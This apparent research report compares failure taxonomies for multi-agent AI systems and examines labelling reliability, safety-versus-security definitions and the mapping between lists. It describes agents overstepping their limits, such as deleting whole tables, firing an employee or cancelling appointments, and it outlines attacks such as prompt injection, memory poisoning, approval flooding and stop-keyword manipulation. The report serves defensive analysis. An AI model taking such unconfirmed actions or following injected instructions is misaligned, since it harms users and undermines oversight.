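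An attribution can be more useful than a category to a developer repairing a particular system, because it identifies which part to look at first. But making one requires judging what would have happened if a step had been different, and a trace records only what happened. The most direct test is to correct the step and rerun the system, perhaps several times, since the model may behave differently on each run.

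The failed login in the MAST data illustrates the difficulty. The decisive step could reasonably be the phone agent's first attempt, which used the wrong kind of username. It could also be the agent's incomplete report or the supervisor's failure to ask about it, since correcting either might still have saved the run. An annotator could therefore choose any of three steps and either of two agents. In and colleagues (2026), whose work Pitre and colleagues also list, examine the limits of attributing a failure to a single root cause.

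Pitre and colleagues provide a small test of how consistently a model can identify when a failure begins. They had a model look for premature consensus in 304 debates, in two independent runs with almost identical definitions. When the model found it in the same debate both times, it gave the same starting round 80.6% of the time. That is fairly consistent, but a debate has at most five rounds. A software agent's trace may have hundreds of steps, so agreeing on the decisive one is presumably much harder.

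### MAST applied to other systems

In *Ask Your Advisor*, researchers at ETH Zurich used MAST to study a system in which a cheap model does the work and can get advice from a stronger one. They gave each failed run a primary failure mode and recorded any other modes that occurred. A model did the labelling, and people checked a subset.

The researchers compared several ways of deciding when the cheap model should get advice. On a set of software repair tasks, poor verification was the primary problem in 86% of the model's failures when it worked alone. That share fell to 34% with a controller that had learned when to call in the advisor. The most common problem was then the cheap model's failure to act on the advice, which accounted for 58% of failures. Human annotators confirmed that the model had received relevant advice in these cases and had not acted on it.

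Ignored input made up 17.3% of failures across all the experiments, about nine times its 1.9% share in MAST's own data. The category was evidently useful for a system that the MAST team had never seen. Its frequency also varied between versions of that system. When the coordinating agent could decide whether to ask for advice, it asked less than once every two runs, and ignored input was never the primary problem on the software tasks. MAST's percentages are therefore a poor guide to what will go wrong in a system whose agents are arranged differently.

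*Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in cloud services. The overall shares of failures it reports are identical to MAST's, so they can't count as a replication. The paper still uses them to claim that a new design would eliminate the kinds of failure that make up more than two-thirds of those observed. That claim has little support unless the agents in the study really failed in the same proportions as MAST's.

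The paper's comparison of successful and failed runs seems to be new, since it gives separate results for models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. With Gemini 3 Flash, needless repetition occurred in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Needless repetition, the most common failure mode in MAST, is thus a weak sign that a run will fail, at least on this kind of task. Some repetition may be a normal part of an investigation.

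### Errors in runs that succeed

Pitre and colleagues also found errors in successful runs, using a model that was not told the outcomes. It identified at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but premature consensus was more common in failed ones, at 71% compared with 20%. The team concluded that successful and failed debates differ more in whether agents recover from mistakes than in whether they make them.

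But the two sets of labels came from different procedures. The instructions for labelling the failed debates said that something had gone wrong and asked the model to explain the failure. This could make the model more likely to label an agreement as premature.

Another of the team's datasets allows a fairer comparison, with 152 pairs of debates, one correct and one incorrect, on the same question. The model that labelled the debates wasn't told which were correct. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. The large difference in the first comparison may therefore come mostly from labelling with the outcome visible, or from harder questions producing both early agreement and wrong answers.

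Hindsight could also affect the cloud study's result for incorrect verification, because anyone who knows that a run failed also knows that any check that approved its result was wrong. To learn which failure modes cause failed runs, researchers would need annotators who don't know the outcome, and ideally runs on the same tasks.

### Agreement on broad and fine labels

Annotators agree more about broad groups than about fine labels. In the second part of the human test by Pitre and colleagues, the annotators saw the taxonomy and chose every label that applied. The team measured agreement by dividing the number of labels that annotators shared by the number that any of them chose. The result was 0.82 for broad groups and 0.73 for fine labels.

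The automatic labels also matched the final human ones better for groups than for fine labels, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.84. F1 penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. The group score is less impressive than it looks, because some groups apply to almost every run. If the human labels were about as frequent as the published ones, a program that assigned the five most common groups to every run, without reading any, would score about 0.77.

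Neither measure corrects for chance. The team does report a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 for the two independent runs that looked for premature consensus. These runs used the same model and nearly the same definition, and had to decide only whether one failure was present. A developer comparing two versions of a system could therefore see a difference that comes partly from the annotator.

*MAESTRO*, the evaluation suite, had three models judge the same agent answers against the same correct answers, using the same six failure types. These types are not MAST's, so the test doesn't measure how reliable MAST is. The models often agreed on whether a run had broadly succeeded, but they differed considerably on the type of failure. In one case, an agent apologised that its tools could not determine which country a politician came from. One judge labelled this an empty answer, and another labelled it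 a wrong fact.

Both judgments are understandable, since the agent wrote something but did not answer the question. A clearer definition could settle that case. In other cases, the judges saw too little of the run to label it accurately. For example, an agent might repeat the right answer in a loop and never finish. A judge that sees only the text could count the run as a success, while someone with the full record would see that it never ended.

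Part of the disagreement over fine labels comes from overlapping definitions. In the debate taxonomy, a group that keeps switching between answers could be labelled "oscillating consensus", "unstable coordination" or "correction drift or oscillation", each from a different broad category. Pitre and colleagues say the right label depends on the role the behaviour plays in the failure. This makes sense in principle, but the annotator must then decide why the debate failed before labelling what happened.

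The broad groups are therefore the most dependable level for comparing runs, as long as the runs are annotated by the same method and with the same taxonomy, because different teams choose different groups. Fine labels are useful for finding examples to read, but small differences in their frequency may come from the annotator or the mix of tasks. Root causes are the least stable when a trace is the only evidence. Shah and colleagues could assign them with more confidence because a developer had usually repaired the fault.

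## How each taxonomy separates safety failures from security failures

Many people call a failure a security failure if somebody caused it on purpose and a safety failure otherwise, but a trace seldom settles the cause. Other people classify failures by what they damage, and some taxonomies don't separate the two kinds at all. The same incident can therefore be a safety failure in one document and a security failure in another.

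### Four rules

At Microsoft, Bryan and colleagues sort by damage: security failures harm the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures harm users or society.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two by intent. It defines safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks and keep its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft's definition includes the same three properties, but for a security problem this paper also requires something worth protecting, an adversary, and a weakness that the adversary can exploit, so an agent that loses data by accident has a safety problem.

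Lin and colleagues explain the distinction between safety and security failures with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that it matches. A checksum won't stop Eve, who wants to alter the message, because she can calculate a new one for her version. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which nobody can calculate without a secret key that only she and Bob have. Noise and Eve can both change the message, but they require different defences because only Eve can adapt to the one Alice uses.

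*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents, adopts these definitions. It lists the inability to stop an agent from deleting files en masse as a safety failure. But it arranges its chapters by remedy, pairing safety with robustness and security with privacy because each pair shares defences. Robustness includes resistance to attacks, so the chapter on safety and robustness lists indirect prompt injection among its risks. Readers who look only at the chapter titles could easily conclude that the survey classifies indirect prompt injection as a safety failure.

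OWASP defines the scope of its lists as security and doesn't divide the entries further. The few accidents it covers, such as faulty logging, mostly resemble something an attacker could also cause. The lists have no obvious place for an agent that simply misunderstands its user.

MAST doesn't separate safety failures from security failures. Its annotators recorded whether a system did its task and, if it didn't, what went wrong. Needless repetition of steps is the same failure mode whether the model lost track of its work or an attacker caused the repetition.

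### Microsoft's scenarios under two of the rules

Bryan and colleagues give a scenario for every failure mode, so readers can compare the labels with the definitions. The table applies the damage rule and the intent rule to six of the more awkward cases.

| Scenario | Microsoft's label | By what it damages | By intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes all the old entries in a database to make room for new ones | Safety | Security: the data is gone | Safety |
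| A user tells an agent to get rid of one record, and it deletes the whole table | Safety | Security: the data is gone | Safety |
| A manager asks an agent for advice about an employee, and it fires the employee | Security | Safety: a person loses a job | Safety |
| An approval request hides the recipients and content of an email, and a sensitive document leaks | Safety | Security: the document is no longer confidential | Safety |
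| An attacker floods a user with approval requests until the user accepts a malicious one | Security | Security: the attacker controls what the system does | Security |
| Data loses its classified label as agents pass it on, and a user sees it without authorization | Security | Security: the data is no longer confidential | Safety |

The intent rule matches Microsoft's label in four of the six cases. The damage rule, which is the one Microsoft states, matches in only two.

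Some of the mismatches are debatable. Microsoft's definition of security covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the agentic system itself, and a database the agent manages might count as a separate system. The failure mode's description supports this reading, since it mentions harm to "users or other systems". But the classified data in the last scenario also came from sources outside the agents, and Microsoft treats its exposure as a security failure.

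One could also defend the label for the dismissal because the agent changed a personnel record without authorization, which is arguably a loss of integrity. But by that reasoning, deleting a database would be one too. Microsoft may have taken both the label and the name from OWASP, whose security list for language-model applications already included "excessive agency."

The two scenarios in which a person approves something harmful are the hardest to reconcile with the definitions. Microsoft classifies the leaked document as a safety failure, even though it is clearly a loss of confidentiality. It differs from the flood of requests because nobody attacked the system.

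Despite its new definitions, the 2025 taxonomy still mostly divides failures by cause, as the 2019 list did. Someone deliberately abuses the system in the scenarios for 14 of the 16 security modes, but in none of those for the 11 safety modes. Sorting the modes by intent would therefore change only two of the 27 labels, those for excessive agency and loss of data provenance.

That count depends on two judgments about intent. The employee who adds flattering entries to his own performance file counts as an attacker, but the user who keeps sharing misogynistic views with an agent until the agent repeats them does not. In the second scenario, which Microsoft calls bias amplification, the user's words enter the agent's memory and change its later behaviour, much as in memory poisoning. If the user had done it to sabotage the agent, the intent rule would make it a security failure, even if every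 message were the same.

Qi, Huang and colleagues acknowledge this grey area in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024). Some people feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A trace contains what they wrote but not why. Investigators can usually tell that a document has leaked long before they know whether anyone intended the leak, so the damage rule is easier to apply early in an investigation.

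### Separate labels for source, failure and harm

Another option is to record the cause and the damage separately, so that neither has to determine the label. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces models that read an agent's trace and judge whether it behaved unsafely. Its taxonomy describes each unsafe trace in three ways:

- The risk source is where the danger came from. There are eight, including indirect prompt injection, misinformation the agent came across, a malicious tool, and the agent's own errors.
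- The failure mode is what the agent did wrong. Six of the 11 modes concern behaviour, such as acting without confirmation, and five concern harmful output.
- The real-world harm is the consequence. The ten kinds include financial loss, loss of privacy and physical injury.

The paper argues that lists that treat safety and security as parallel classes produce overlapping labels, because security categories usually describe threats while safety categories usually describe harms. It uses "safety" to cover both and the three labels to make finer distinctions.

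In Microsoft's dismissal scenario, the source would be the agent's own error, the failure mode would be an action without confirmation, and the harm would probably be financial, since the employee loses a salary. If the agent had instead fired the employee because someone hid an instruction to do so in a document it read, the source would change to indirect prompt injection, but the failure mode and the harm would stay the same. A company could then count all unconfirmed actions together and still see how many began with an attack.

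The result is less satisfactory as an explanation. The agent could fire the employee only because somebody had given it access to every function of the personnel system. None of the eight sources covers excessive permissions, so the label identifies the agent's reasoning as the cause and omits the developer's decision to grant that access.

It can also be unclear which of the three labels a problem belongs to. The paper's introduction gives unauthorized access as an example of a harm, but a page later the paper uses it to illustrate how a risk shows up in an agent's behaviour. Annotators would need clearer instructions for choosing between the labels.

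*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three dimensions and adds narrower categories for particular kinds of agent. For coding agents, it adds "destructive workspace mutation", a name that could cover an agent's mistake as well as an attack. Results for different agents remain comparable by source, failure mode and harm. But each unsafe trace gets only one primary label on each dimension, so a run in which an agent both leaks a file and deletes it would have to count mainly as a leak or a deletion.

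*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which comes from Singapore's government technology agency and a local university and handles permissions better. A company using the framework first identifies whether a risk comes from a component, the overall design, or a capability such as running code. The company then chooses one of three failure modes: the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Finally, it selects at least one hazard from a list of four security hazards and five safety hazards.

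In this framework, the cause of the dismissal would be the design of roles and access controls, which is also what would need to be fixed. The failure mode would be agent failure. The closest hazard is probably unintended use of an application, which is a security hazard, so the label would match Microsoft's. The framework also has a safety hazard for physical and psychological harm, but that hazard refers to users, and the employee wasn't using the agent.

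The failure mode and the hazard can vary independently. For example, Khoo and colleagues classify an agent overwhelming a database with badly written or repeated queries as a security risk caused by agent failure. Lin and colleagues' definitions would rule out that combination. Khoo and colleagues classify prompt injection through malicious websites as both a security risk and a safety risk.

Khoo and colleagues describe the division of hazards as only "a heuristic" for finding risks and warn against treating it as a strict principle of classification. Their failure modes aren't strictly divided by cause either. Tool malfunction includes tools that an attacker has compromised as well as tools that break or were never good enough for the job, so a company that wanted to separate attacks from accidents would have to split that category itself.

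### Attacks and accidents with the same symptoms

Separate labels are useful only if attacks and accidents can produce the same failure mode. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that they do in *LumiMAS*. They built software that monitors running multi-agent systems and matched several attacks, along with hallucination, to the failure modes in MAST. The attacks include direct prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into the request itself.

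| MAST failure mode | Matching attacks | Matching accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | Direct injection that exhausts resources; indirect injection | None listed |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | Direct injection that plants a backdoor | None listed |
| 1.3 Step repetition | Direct injection that exhausts resources; indirect injection | None listed |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Direct injection of misinformation; memory poisoning | Hallucination |
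| 2.1 Conversation reset | Indirect injection | Hallucination |
| 2.3 Task derailment | Direct and indirect injection; memory poisoning | Hallucination |
| 2.4 Information withholding | Direct and indirect injection | None listed |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | Direct and indirect injection; memory poisoning | None listed |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | Memory poisoning | Hallucination |

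The mapping links four of these nine modes to both accidents and attacks, and the other five only to attacks. But those five also occur in MAST's own traces, where nobody attacked the systems. Together, the two studies suggest that any of the nine can happen by accident or through an attack.

The mapping is part of Solomon and colleagues' threat model, so it rests on what they expect each attack to do rather than on counts of labelled runs. It would be more convincing if annotators had labelled attacked and unattacked runs without knowing which were which. The mapping also omits five MAST modes, including both modes that concern poor verification.

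An annotator with the full trace can sometimes identify a cause that the symptom doesn't reveal. If agents drift from their task after reading a web page, the annotator may find a hidden instruction on that page. Memory poisoning is harder to recognise because the attacker may have planted the instruction weeks earlier, in a different run. The trace of the later run would show only an agent reading its stored notes and then behaving strangely.

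The monitoring software learns what normal runs look like from features such as how long each agent takes, how many tools it uses and what it writes. It flags runs that deviate from this pattern, whatever the cause, so an operator could stop a suspicious run before knowing whether an attacker was involved. After a run is flagged, one language-model agent chooses a likely type of failure or decides that the run was harmless, while another looks for the agent where the trouble began.

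### Arguments for keeping the division

The best reason to separate attacks from accidents is that they need different tests. Qi, Huang and colleagues point out that accidental failures are fairly stable, so engineers can estimate their frequency from a large enough sample of ordinary use. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods when a defence works, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future attacks. A failure that happens by accident once in a million runs may happen every time if an attacker can control its trigger.

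Suppose an email assistant handles 1,000 messages a day and one message in a million makes it delete the mailbox. That would happen by accident about once in three years, and a company might accept the risk. But someone who discovered the wording that triggers the deletion could cause it immediately. Testing the assistant on 10,000 ordinary messages would probably not reveal the problem, so the company would need people to search for such wording.

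The same protection can do well in a safety test and badly in a security test. In 2024, Qi, Huang and colleagues found that training models to follow human values and filtering their input and output reduced accidental harm, but attackers could still easily bypass these measures. A single score for both would have made the measures look either useless or much safer than they were.

Safety and security work also require different skills. Studying accidental harm requires understanding how a system affects its users and society, while defending against attacks requires thinking like an attacker. Specialists in the two fields may also disagree about what counts as a failure. When researchers tricked chatbots into explaining how to build a bomb, critics replied that the instructions were too naive to be dangerous. A security specialist would still count the broken safeguard as a failure, because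 a more capable model might rely on the same one. By the same reasoning, bypassing an agent's approval step would be a serious failure even if the tester used the bypass only to send a harmless email.

Lin and colleagues add that safety and security failures have different remedies, as with the checksum and the authentication code. This is true of some remedies for agents. Limiting how often an agent can ask for approval would help against an attacker who floods the user with requests, but it wouldn't help a user who receives a single request that omits the recipients.

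### Arguments against it

Bryan and colleagues recommend seven areas of defence and don't assign any of them to safety or security. Most would help with both kinds of failure. Isolating an agent from systems it doesn't need could keep an attacker from reaching a company's database and keep the agent from damaging it by mistake. Good logs let users understand a decision and let security staff notice an intrusion. Only the controls on indirect prompt injection clearly presuppose an attacker.

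Separating safety from security could cause trouble, for example with the approval screen. The 2025 taxonomy lists uninformative approval requests under safety and floods of requests under security. Microsoft now advises companies to audit the screen "as a security control", although a clearer screen would prevent accidents as well as attacks. If a company gave each half of the taxonomy to a different team, the security team might never see the problem of uninformative requests, and the safety team might leave the screen to the security team.

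Similar gaps can appear in policy. Qi, Huang and colleagues imagine academics calling for "AI safety" regulation on the assumption that it includes security, while policymakers use a narrower definition and leave security out. Funding programmes already make this distinction. One at the US National Science Foundation explicitly excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, although DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that kind of work separately. Qi, Huang and colleagues want policymakers to keep the two terms distinct but name both goals explicitly, so that neither is left out.

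In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, treat safety as the overall goal of preventing unacceptable harm, whether accidental or deliberate. Security failures matter in this view largely because of the harm they cause. The researchers argue that standard software vulnerability scores, which rate the flaw in a component, can't capture what that flaw may do to a user once several components interact.

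Ghosh and colleagues use "safety" and "security" interchangeably because security problems and other problems can both hurt users. In one of their examples, which involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to plan an efficient day, and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work.

The paper's own experiments suggest that this goes too far. The published dataset contains 10,796 traces from tests of a research assistant, divided into a security set and a safety set with separate threat models. The safety set also consists mostly of attacks, in this case attempts to make the assistant produce harmful content. The two sets therefore differ in the kind of harm, and neither shows how often the assistant makes errors like cancelling an appointment by mistake, although a reader could easily assume from the name that the safety set does.

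Lin and colleagues want to keep the distinction between safety and security, but they accept that either kind of failure can lead to the other. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car may cause a crash, and an attacker who knows about a model's bias may exploit it to spread disinformation. They propose coordinating safety and security work throughout a system's life.

Separating safety failures from security failures is easiest to justify in testing and hardest to justify in design and in assigning responsibility. A company could therefore make one team responsible for the whole approval screen but have it test for each kind of failure separately. The team would count how often users in ordinary work approve something they would have refused with full information, and hire red teamers to try to get a harmful action approved.

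## Which failures the taxonomies have in common

The Microsoft and OWASP taxonomies describe mostly the same attacks, so a developer could merge them by subject into a single checklist fairly easily. MAST is harder to add, because its entries and theirs can cover the same subject, such as messages between agents, but describe different failures that need different repairs.

### The three lists side by side

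The table groups the entries under eleven subjects. A match is full if a typical case of one entry is also a typical case of the other, and partial if only some cases fit both. "None" means one side has no entry, or the entries share a subject but no typical case. Entries marked 2026 are ones Microsoft added in version 2.0.

The marks are this report's own, based on comparing the taxonomies' definitions. Bryan and colleagues name OWASP's threat catalogue as an influence but don't match its threats to their own failure modes. Cemri and colleagues cite neither Microsoft's taxonomy nor OWASP. Another reader could reasonably change a few of the marks.

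| Subject | Microsoft | OWASP Top 10 | MAST | Microsoft with OWASP | MAST with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected goals | Agent compromise; indirect prompt injection; goal hijacking (2026); computer-use visual attack (2026) | ASI01 goal hijack | 2.3 task derailment | Full | Partial |
| Memory and context | Memory poisoning; knowledge base poisoning; session context contamination (2026) | ASI06 memory and context poisoning | 1.4 loss of conversation history; 2.1 conversation reset | Full | None |
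| False identity and excess permission | Agent impersonation; incorrect permissions; inter-agent trust escalation (2026) | ASI03 identity and privilege abuse | 1.2 disobey role specification | Full | Partial |
| Compromised components | Function compromise; agent provisioning poisoning; supply chain compromise (2026); MCP and plugin abuse (2026) | ASI04 supply chain | No entry | Full | None |
| Misused tools and unsafe actions | Insufficient isolation; excessive agency; misinterpretation of instructions | ASI02 tool misuse; ASI05 unexpected code execution | 1.1 disobey task specification; 2.6 reasoning-action mismatch | Partial | Partial |
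| Messages between agents | Agent impersonation; multi-agent jailbreaks; loss of data provenance; intra-agent responsible-AI issues; inter-agent trust escalation (2026) | ASI07 insecure inter-agent communication | 2.2 fail to ask for clarification; 2.4 information withholding; 2.5 ignored other agent's input | Partial | Partial with Microsoft, none with OWASP |
| Spreading errors | Hallucinations; bias amplification | ASI08 cascading failures | 3.2 no or incomplete verification | Partial | Partial |
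| Weak human approval | Human-in-the-loop bypass; insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | ASI09 human-agent trust exploitation | No entry | Partial | None |
| Rogue agents | Agent injection; prioritization leading to user safety issues | ASI10 rogue agents | No entry | Partial | None |
| Poor verification | No entry | No entry | 3.2 no or incomplete verification; 3.3 incorrect verification | None | None |
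| Stopping too late or too early | Resource exhaustion; agent flow manipulation | No entry | 1.3 step repetition; 1.5 unaware of termination conditions; 3.1 premature termination | None | Partial with Microsoft, none with OWASP |

Six of Microsoft's modes fit none of these subjects: harms of allocation, organizational knowledge loss, parasocial relationships, user impersonation, insufficient transparency, and capability or architecture disclosure. OWASP's longer catalogue lists untraceable actions as a threat, but its Top 10 doesn't.

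No MAST category fully matches a category in either of the other lists, and most of the partial matches hold only if the cause of the failure is ignored. If a hidden instruction makes agents drift from their task, a MAST annotator could label the run as task derailment and a security analyst could call it goal hijack. Without the hidden instruction, only task derailment would fit. The match on identity is even weaker. In ChatDev, the product officer agent ended conversations that the chief executive agent was supposed to end. It used authority it didn't have, but it never pretended to be another agent or obtained anyone's credentials.

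The expert lists from Microsoft and OWASP both recommend checks as a defence, but neither has an entry for poor verification. Threat modellers treat a missing check as a missing defence against some other failure. The MAST annotators counted missing and faulty checks as failures in their own right, and these two modes make up 17.3% of the failures in their data.

The three MAST modes about stopping account for 34.3% of the failures, but the Top 10 has no entry for them. Microsoft's taxonomy has two modes with similar symptoms. In its resource exhaustion scenario, an attacker's prompt makes a system call its reviewer agent 100,000 times, which would look like extreme needless repetition in a trace. In flow manipulation, an attacker can end the run early by triggering the framework's stop keyword.

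ChatDev has the weakness that this second attack exploits. Two of its agents work on each subtask, and either can end their conversation by writing a set phrase. The product officer agent did this too early by accident, and an attacker who could influence its output might trigger the same failure deliberately. Cemri and colleagues' fix, which let only the senior agent end a conversation, would help against both the accident and the attack, though an attacker could still try to influence the senior agent.

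### Microsoft and OWASP on attacks

All four full matches between the Microsoft and OWASP taxonomies concern attacks, but the two organisations categorise even these differently. Microsoft separates instructions planted in an agent's memory from false material planted in its reference documents. According to TechRepublic, OWASP's ASI06 covers both, although OWASP's threat catalogue leaves reference documents to OWASP's list for language-model applications.

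The partial matches differ more in scope. ASI09 covers attackers who exploit a user's trust, whereas Microsoft's two modes on human approval also cover users worn down by repeated requests and users who approve something because the request gave too little information. ASI08 covers any fault that spreads between agents. Microsoft's taxonomy has no general entry for such faults, only one for bias that agents pass on and one for hallucinations, whether or not they spread.

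Microsoft's 2026 additions brought its taxonomy closer to the list OWASP had published six months earlier. Five of the seven have a close counterpart there:

- Goal hijacking corresponds to ASI01, which has nearly the same name.
- Agentic supply chain compromise corresponds to ASI04, again with nearly the same name.
- Session context contamination falls within ASI06, which includes an agent's short-term context.
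- Inter-agent trust escalation is close to ASI03. Microsoft compares it to the confused deputy problem, which also describes OWASP's example for that entry, and Fidelis Security, a security company, includes exploited trust between agents in its summary of ASI03.
- MCP and plugin abuse overlaps with ASI04, for which Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an exploit involving GitHub and MCP.

The other two additions have no entry of their own in the Top 10. An instruction hidden in an image on a screen could count as goal hijack, since it changes the agent's goal, but OWASP doesn't single out agents that work through a screen. An agent that reveals its tools and approval rules fits none of the ten entries well.

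Some of this convergence is in naming more than coverage. Users of the 2025 version could already classify a hijacked goal as agent compromise and a malicious plugin as a compromised function. Microsoft has now split these broad entries into categories closer to OWASP's. This makes the documents easier to use together, but it adds less coverage than the count of seven suggests.

It isn't known whether OWASP's list influenced the revision. Microsoft attributes the changes to its red team's experience and to developments such as the spread of MCP, and doesn't mention OWASP in its announcement. OWASP's contributors were watching the same developments, so the two groups could have arrived at similar categories independently. But members of Microsoft's red team had also reviewed OWASP's list in the meantime, so either group could have taken ideas from the other.

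### Messages between agents

All three taxonomies have entries about messages between agents. A developer might conclude that these entries describe the same danger, and that a defence against one version would work against the others.

ASI07 concerns messages that an attacker has forged or interfered with. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* describes how an attacker might insert hidden instructions into an unencrypted message between agents, or resend an old message that grants access its sender no longer has. It also lists forcing agents to use an older version of their protocol, which can let an attacker change their objectives.

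Most of Microsoft's entries on the subject also involve an attacker, such as someone who gives their own agent the name of a real one so that it receives the real agent's work. For high-risk systems, Microsoft now recommends that every message carry a verifiable claim of identity, backed by credentials issued to the agent at setup. It also recommends that an orchestrator not grant extra permissions based only on the role an agent claims.

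In the failed AppWorld login described in the MAST paper, the phone agent told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong, but not that the app required a phone number as the username. The report came from the phone agent and arrived unaltered, so the supervisor could have verified both facts and still not known what to do.

MCP and Agent2Agent standardise how agents exchange messages with tools and with each other. Cemri and colleagues found failures even between agents in the same framework that wrote to each other in ordinary language, so incompatible formats can't explain these failures. They attribute them to agents failing to work out what other agents needed to know. They suggest improving the content of messages and perhaps training models to infer what others need, but they didn't test such training.

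That explanation is plausible, but the login trace doesn't establish it. The phone agent's own first attempt used the wrong format, so it may have overlooked the requirement rather than misjudged what the supervisor needed. Its general instruction to seek clarification from the supervisor whenever necessary was evidently not enough.

The remedies for different versions of the login example overlap little. The table compares two of these remedies, signed messages and a rule that the phone agent must attach the app's documentation whenever a login fails.

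| What goes wrong | Would signed messages help? | Would the documentation rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's agent sends false login details in the supervisor's name | Yes, if the phone agent checks the signature | No |
| An attacker resends an old message that the supervisor really signed | Only if the signature also covers a time or a serial number | No |
| The phone agent leaves out the username format by mistake | No | Yes |
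| The phone agent reports the format, and the supervisor ignores it | No | No |
| An attacker controls the phone agent and makes it leave out the format | No, because its signature is genuine | Only if ordinary software attaches the documentation |

If an attacker controlled the phone agent and made it leave out the documentation, the trace could look the same as the trace of the honest mistake. Both would fit MAST's label for withheld information. Having ordinary software send the documentation straight to the supervisor would help in both cases because the phone agent could not leave it out, although the supervisor would still have to read it.

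Some of Microsoft's entries on messages don't require an attacker. The closest to MAST is loss of data provenance, where agents pass on classified data without the label that marks it as classified. As in the login failure, an agent has important information and fails to pass it on. A signature would identify the agent that passed on the data but wouldn't restore the label. The login failure stopped the agents from completing their task, whereas the missing label leads to a leak, and the user might still get an answer. MAST annotators who looked only for unfinished tasks could therefore miss it.

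A developer who merges the three lists should therefore split this subject into at least two checks. The first is whether the receiving agent can tell who sent a message and whether anyone changed it. The second is whether the message contains what the receiver needs and whether the receiver acts on it.

### Published mappings

Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe OWASP's agentic Top 10 as a shared language that maps to OWASP's list for language-model applications and to other efforts, including a standard for scoring AI vulnerabilities. They also updated the threat catalogue to match the Top 10. These links let a company that already uses one OWASP document find related advice in another, but they don't test the categories against anyone else's evidence.

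Even mappings to the same list differ. While drafting ASI07, OWASP's contributors linked it to five entries in the list for language-model applications: prompt injection, supply chain, data and model poisoning, improper output handling and excessive agency. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, linked only data poisoning to the corresponding threat in OWASP's catalogue, agent communication poisoning.

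Both choices are defensible, since a forged message is false data and can also carry an injected instruction. But a developer who followed the consultancy's link would find advice about poisoned data and might miss the advice on prompt injection. The link is also outdated, because data poisoning was fourth on the list, as LLM04, and has since dropped to fifth, behind supply chain risks. Anyone who looks up LLM04 in the new edition will presumably find the wrong entry.

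Tech Jacks Solutions also judges 11 of OWASP's 15 original threats to be new with agents, and notes that this is its own analysis, not OWASP's. Microsoft counted 10 of its 27 failure modes as novel. The proportions aren't directly comparable because the lists differ, but the two also disagree about similar entries. Tech Jacks Solutions counts the manipulation of people through agents as new, while Microsoft classifies bypass of human approval, which includes persuading someone to approve a malicious action, as an existing failure.

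Solomon and colleagues' mapping comes closest to joining the security lists to MAST, matching attacks to nine of its modes. It matches more loosely than the side-by-side table does. For example, it links memory poisoning to loss of conversation history, which the table does not. Solomon and colleagues were predicting what an attack might lead to, and poisoned notes could well make an agent disregard a recent exchange. The definitions still describe different events, because memory poisoning adds false information rather than removing a true record.

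### How independent the lists are

If Microsoft and OWASP had searched for failures separately, the overlap between their lists would say something about how many they had both missed. Suppose two teams each find 20 failures and ten are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's failures, so it has probably found about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 40:

estimated total = (first team's failures × second team's failures) / failures found by both

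If the two lists have 18 failures in common, the estimated total falls to about 22, and the lists look nearly complete. But the estimate is reliable only if the teams search independently and every failure is about equally easy to find. If the second team has read the first team's list, or both teams look only for attacks, the overlap will be large even if many failures remain undiscovered.

Microsoft and OWASP meet neither condition. Bryan and colleagues draw on OWASP's threat catalogue and also cite OWASP's older list for language-model applications when they discuss overreliance. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present Microsoft's citation of the catalogue as a sign of its success. The citation is good evidence that people use the catalogue, but it also makes the later agreement between Microsoft and OWASP less informative.

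Some of the same people appear in both Microsoft's and OWASP's work. Bryan and another leader of Microsoft's red team reviewed the Top 10. OWASP (2025) also quotes Ken Huang as a contributor, and Microsoft's 2025 paper lists a software project that appears to be his as related work. This overlap isn't improper, since the field is small and OWASP invites outside experts, but it means the lists aren't two separate attempts to find everything that can go wrong.

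Other security lists have similar connections. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that the framework from NVIDIA and Lakera refers heavily to OWASP's threat-modelling guide, so its agreement with OWASP is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers and identifies nine classes of failure. At least six also appear in the other security lists: indirect prompt injection, tool misuse, memory poisoning, supply chain compromise, privilege escalation, and abuse of delegation between agents. One incident can belong to several classes.

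But Chen and colleagues excluded papers about hallucination that had no security implications, so their review could not have found many of the accidents in MAST. Of the 50 papers they reviewed, 33 present attacks, defences or benchmarks, three are audits, and two are about running agents in practice. Only ten had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, and 37 were preprints. The agreement confirms that security researchers recognise the same attacks, but it doesn't show that those attacks make up most failures.

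The agreement between Microsoft and OWASP is stronger evidence that individual entries are real failures than that the lists are complete. Memory poisoning is on both lists, and Microsoft's red team has repeatedly made it work on deployed systems, which would support the entry even if one organisation had copied it from the other. But more successful attacks would not reveal a failure that neither organisation had thought to look for.

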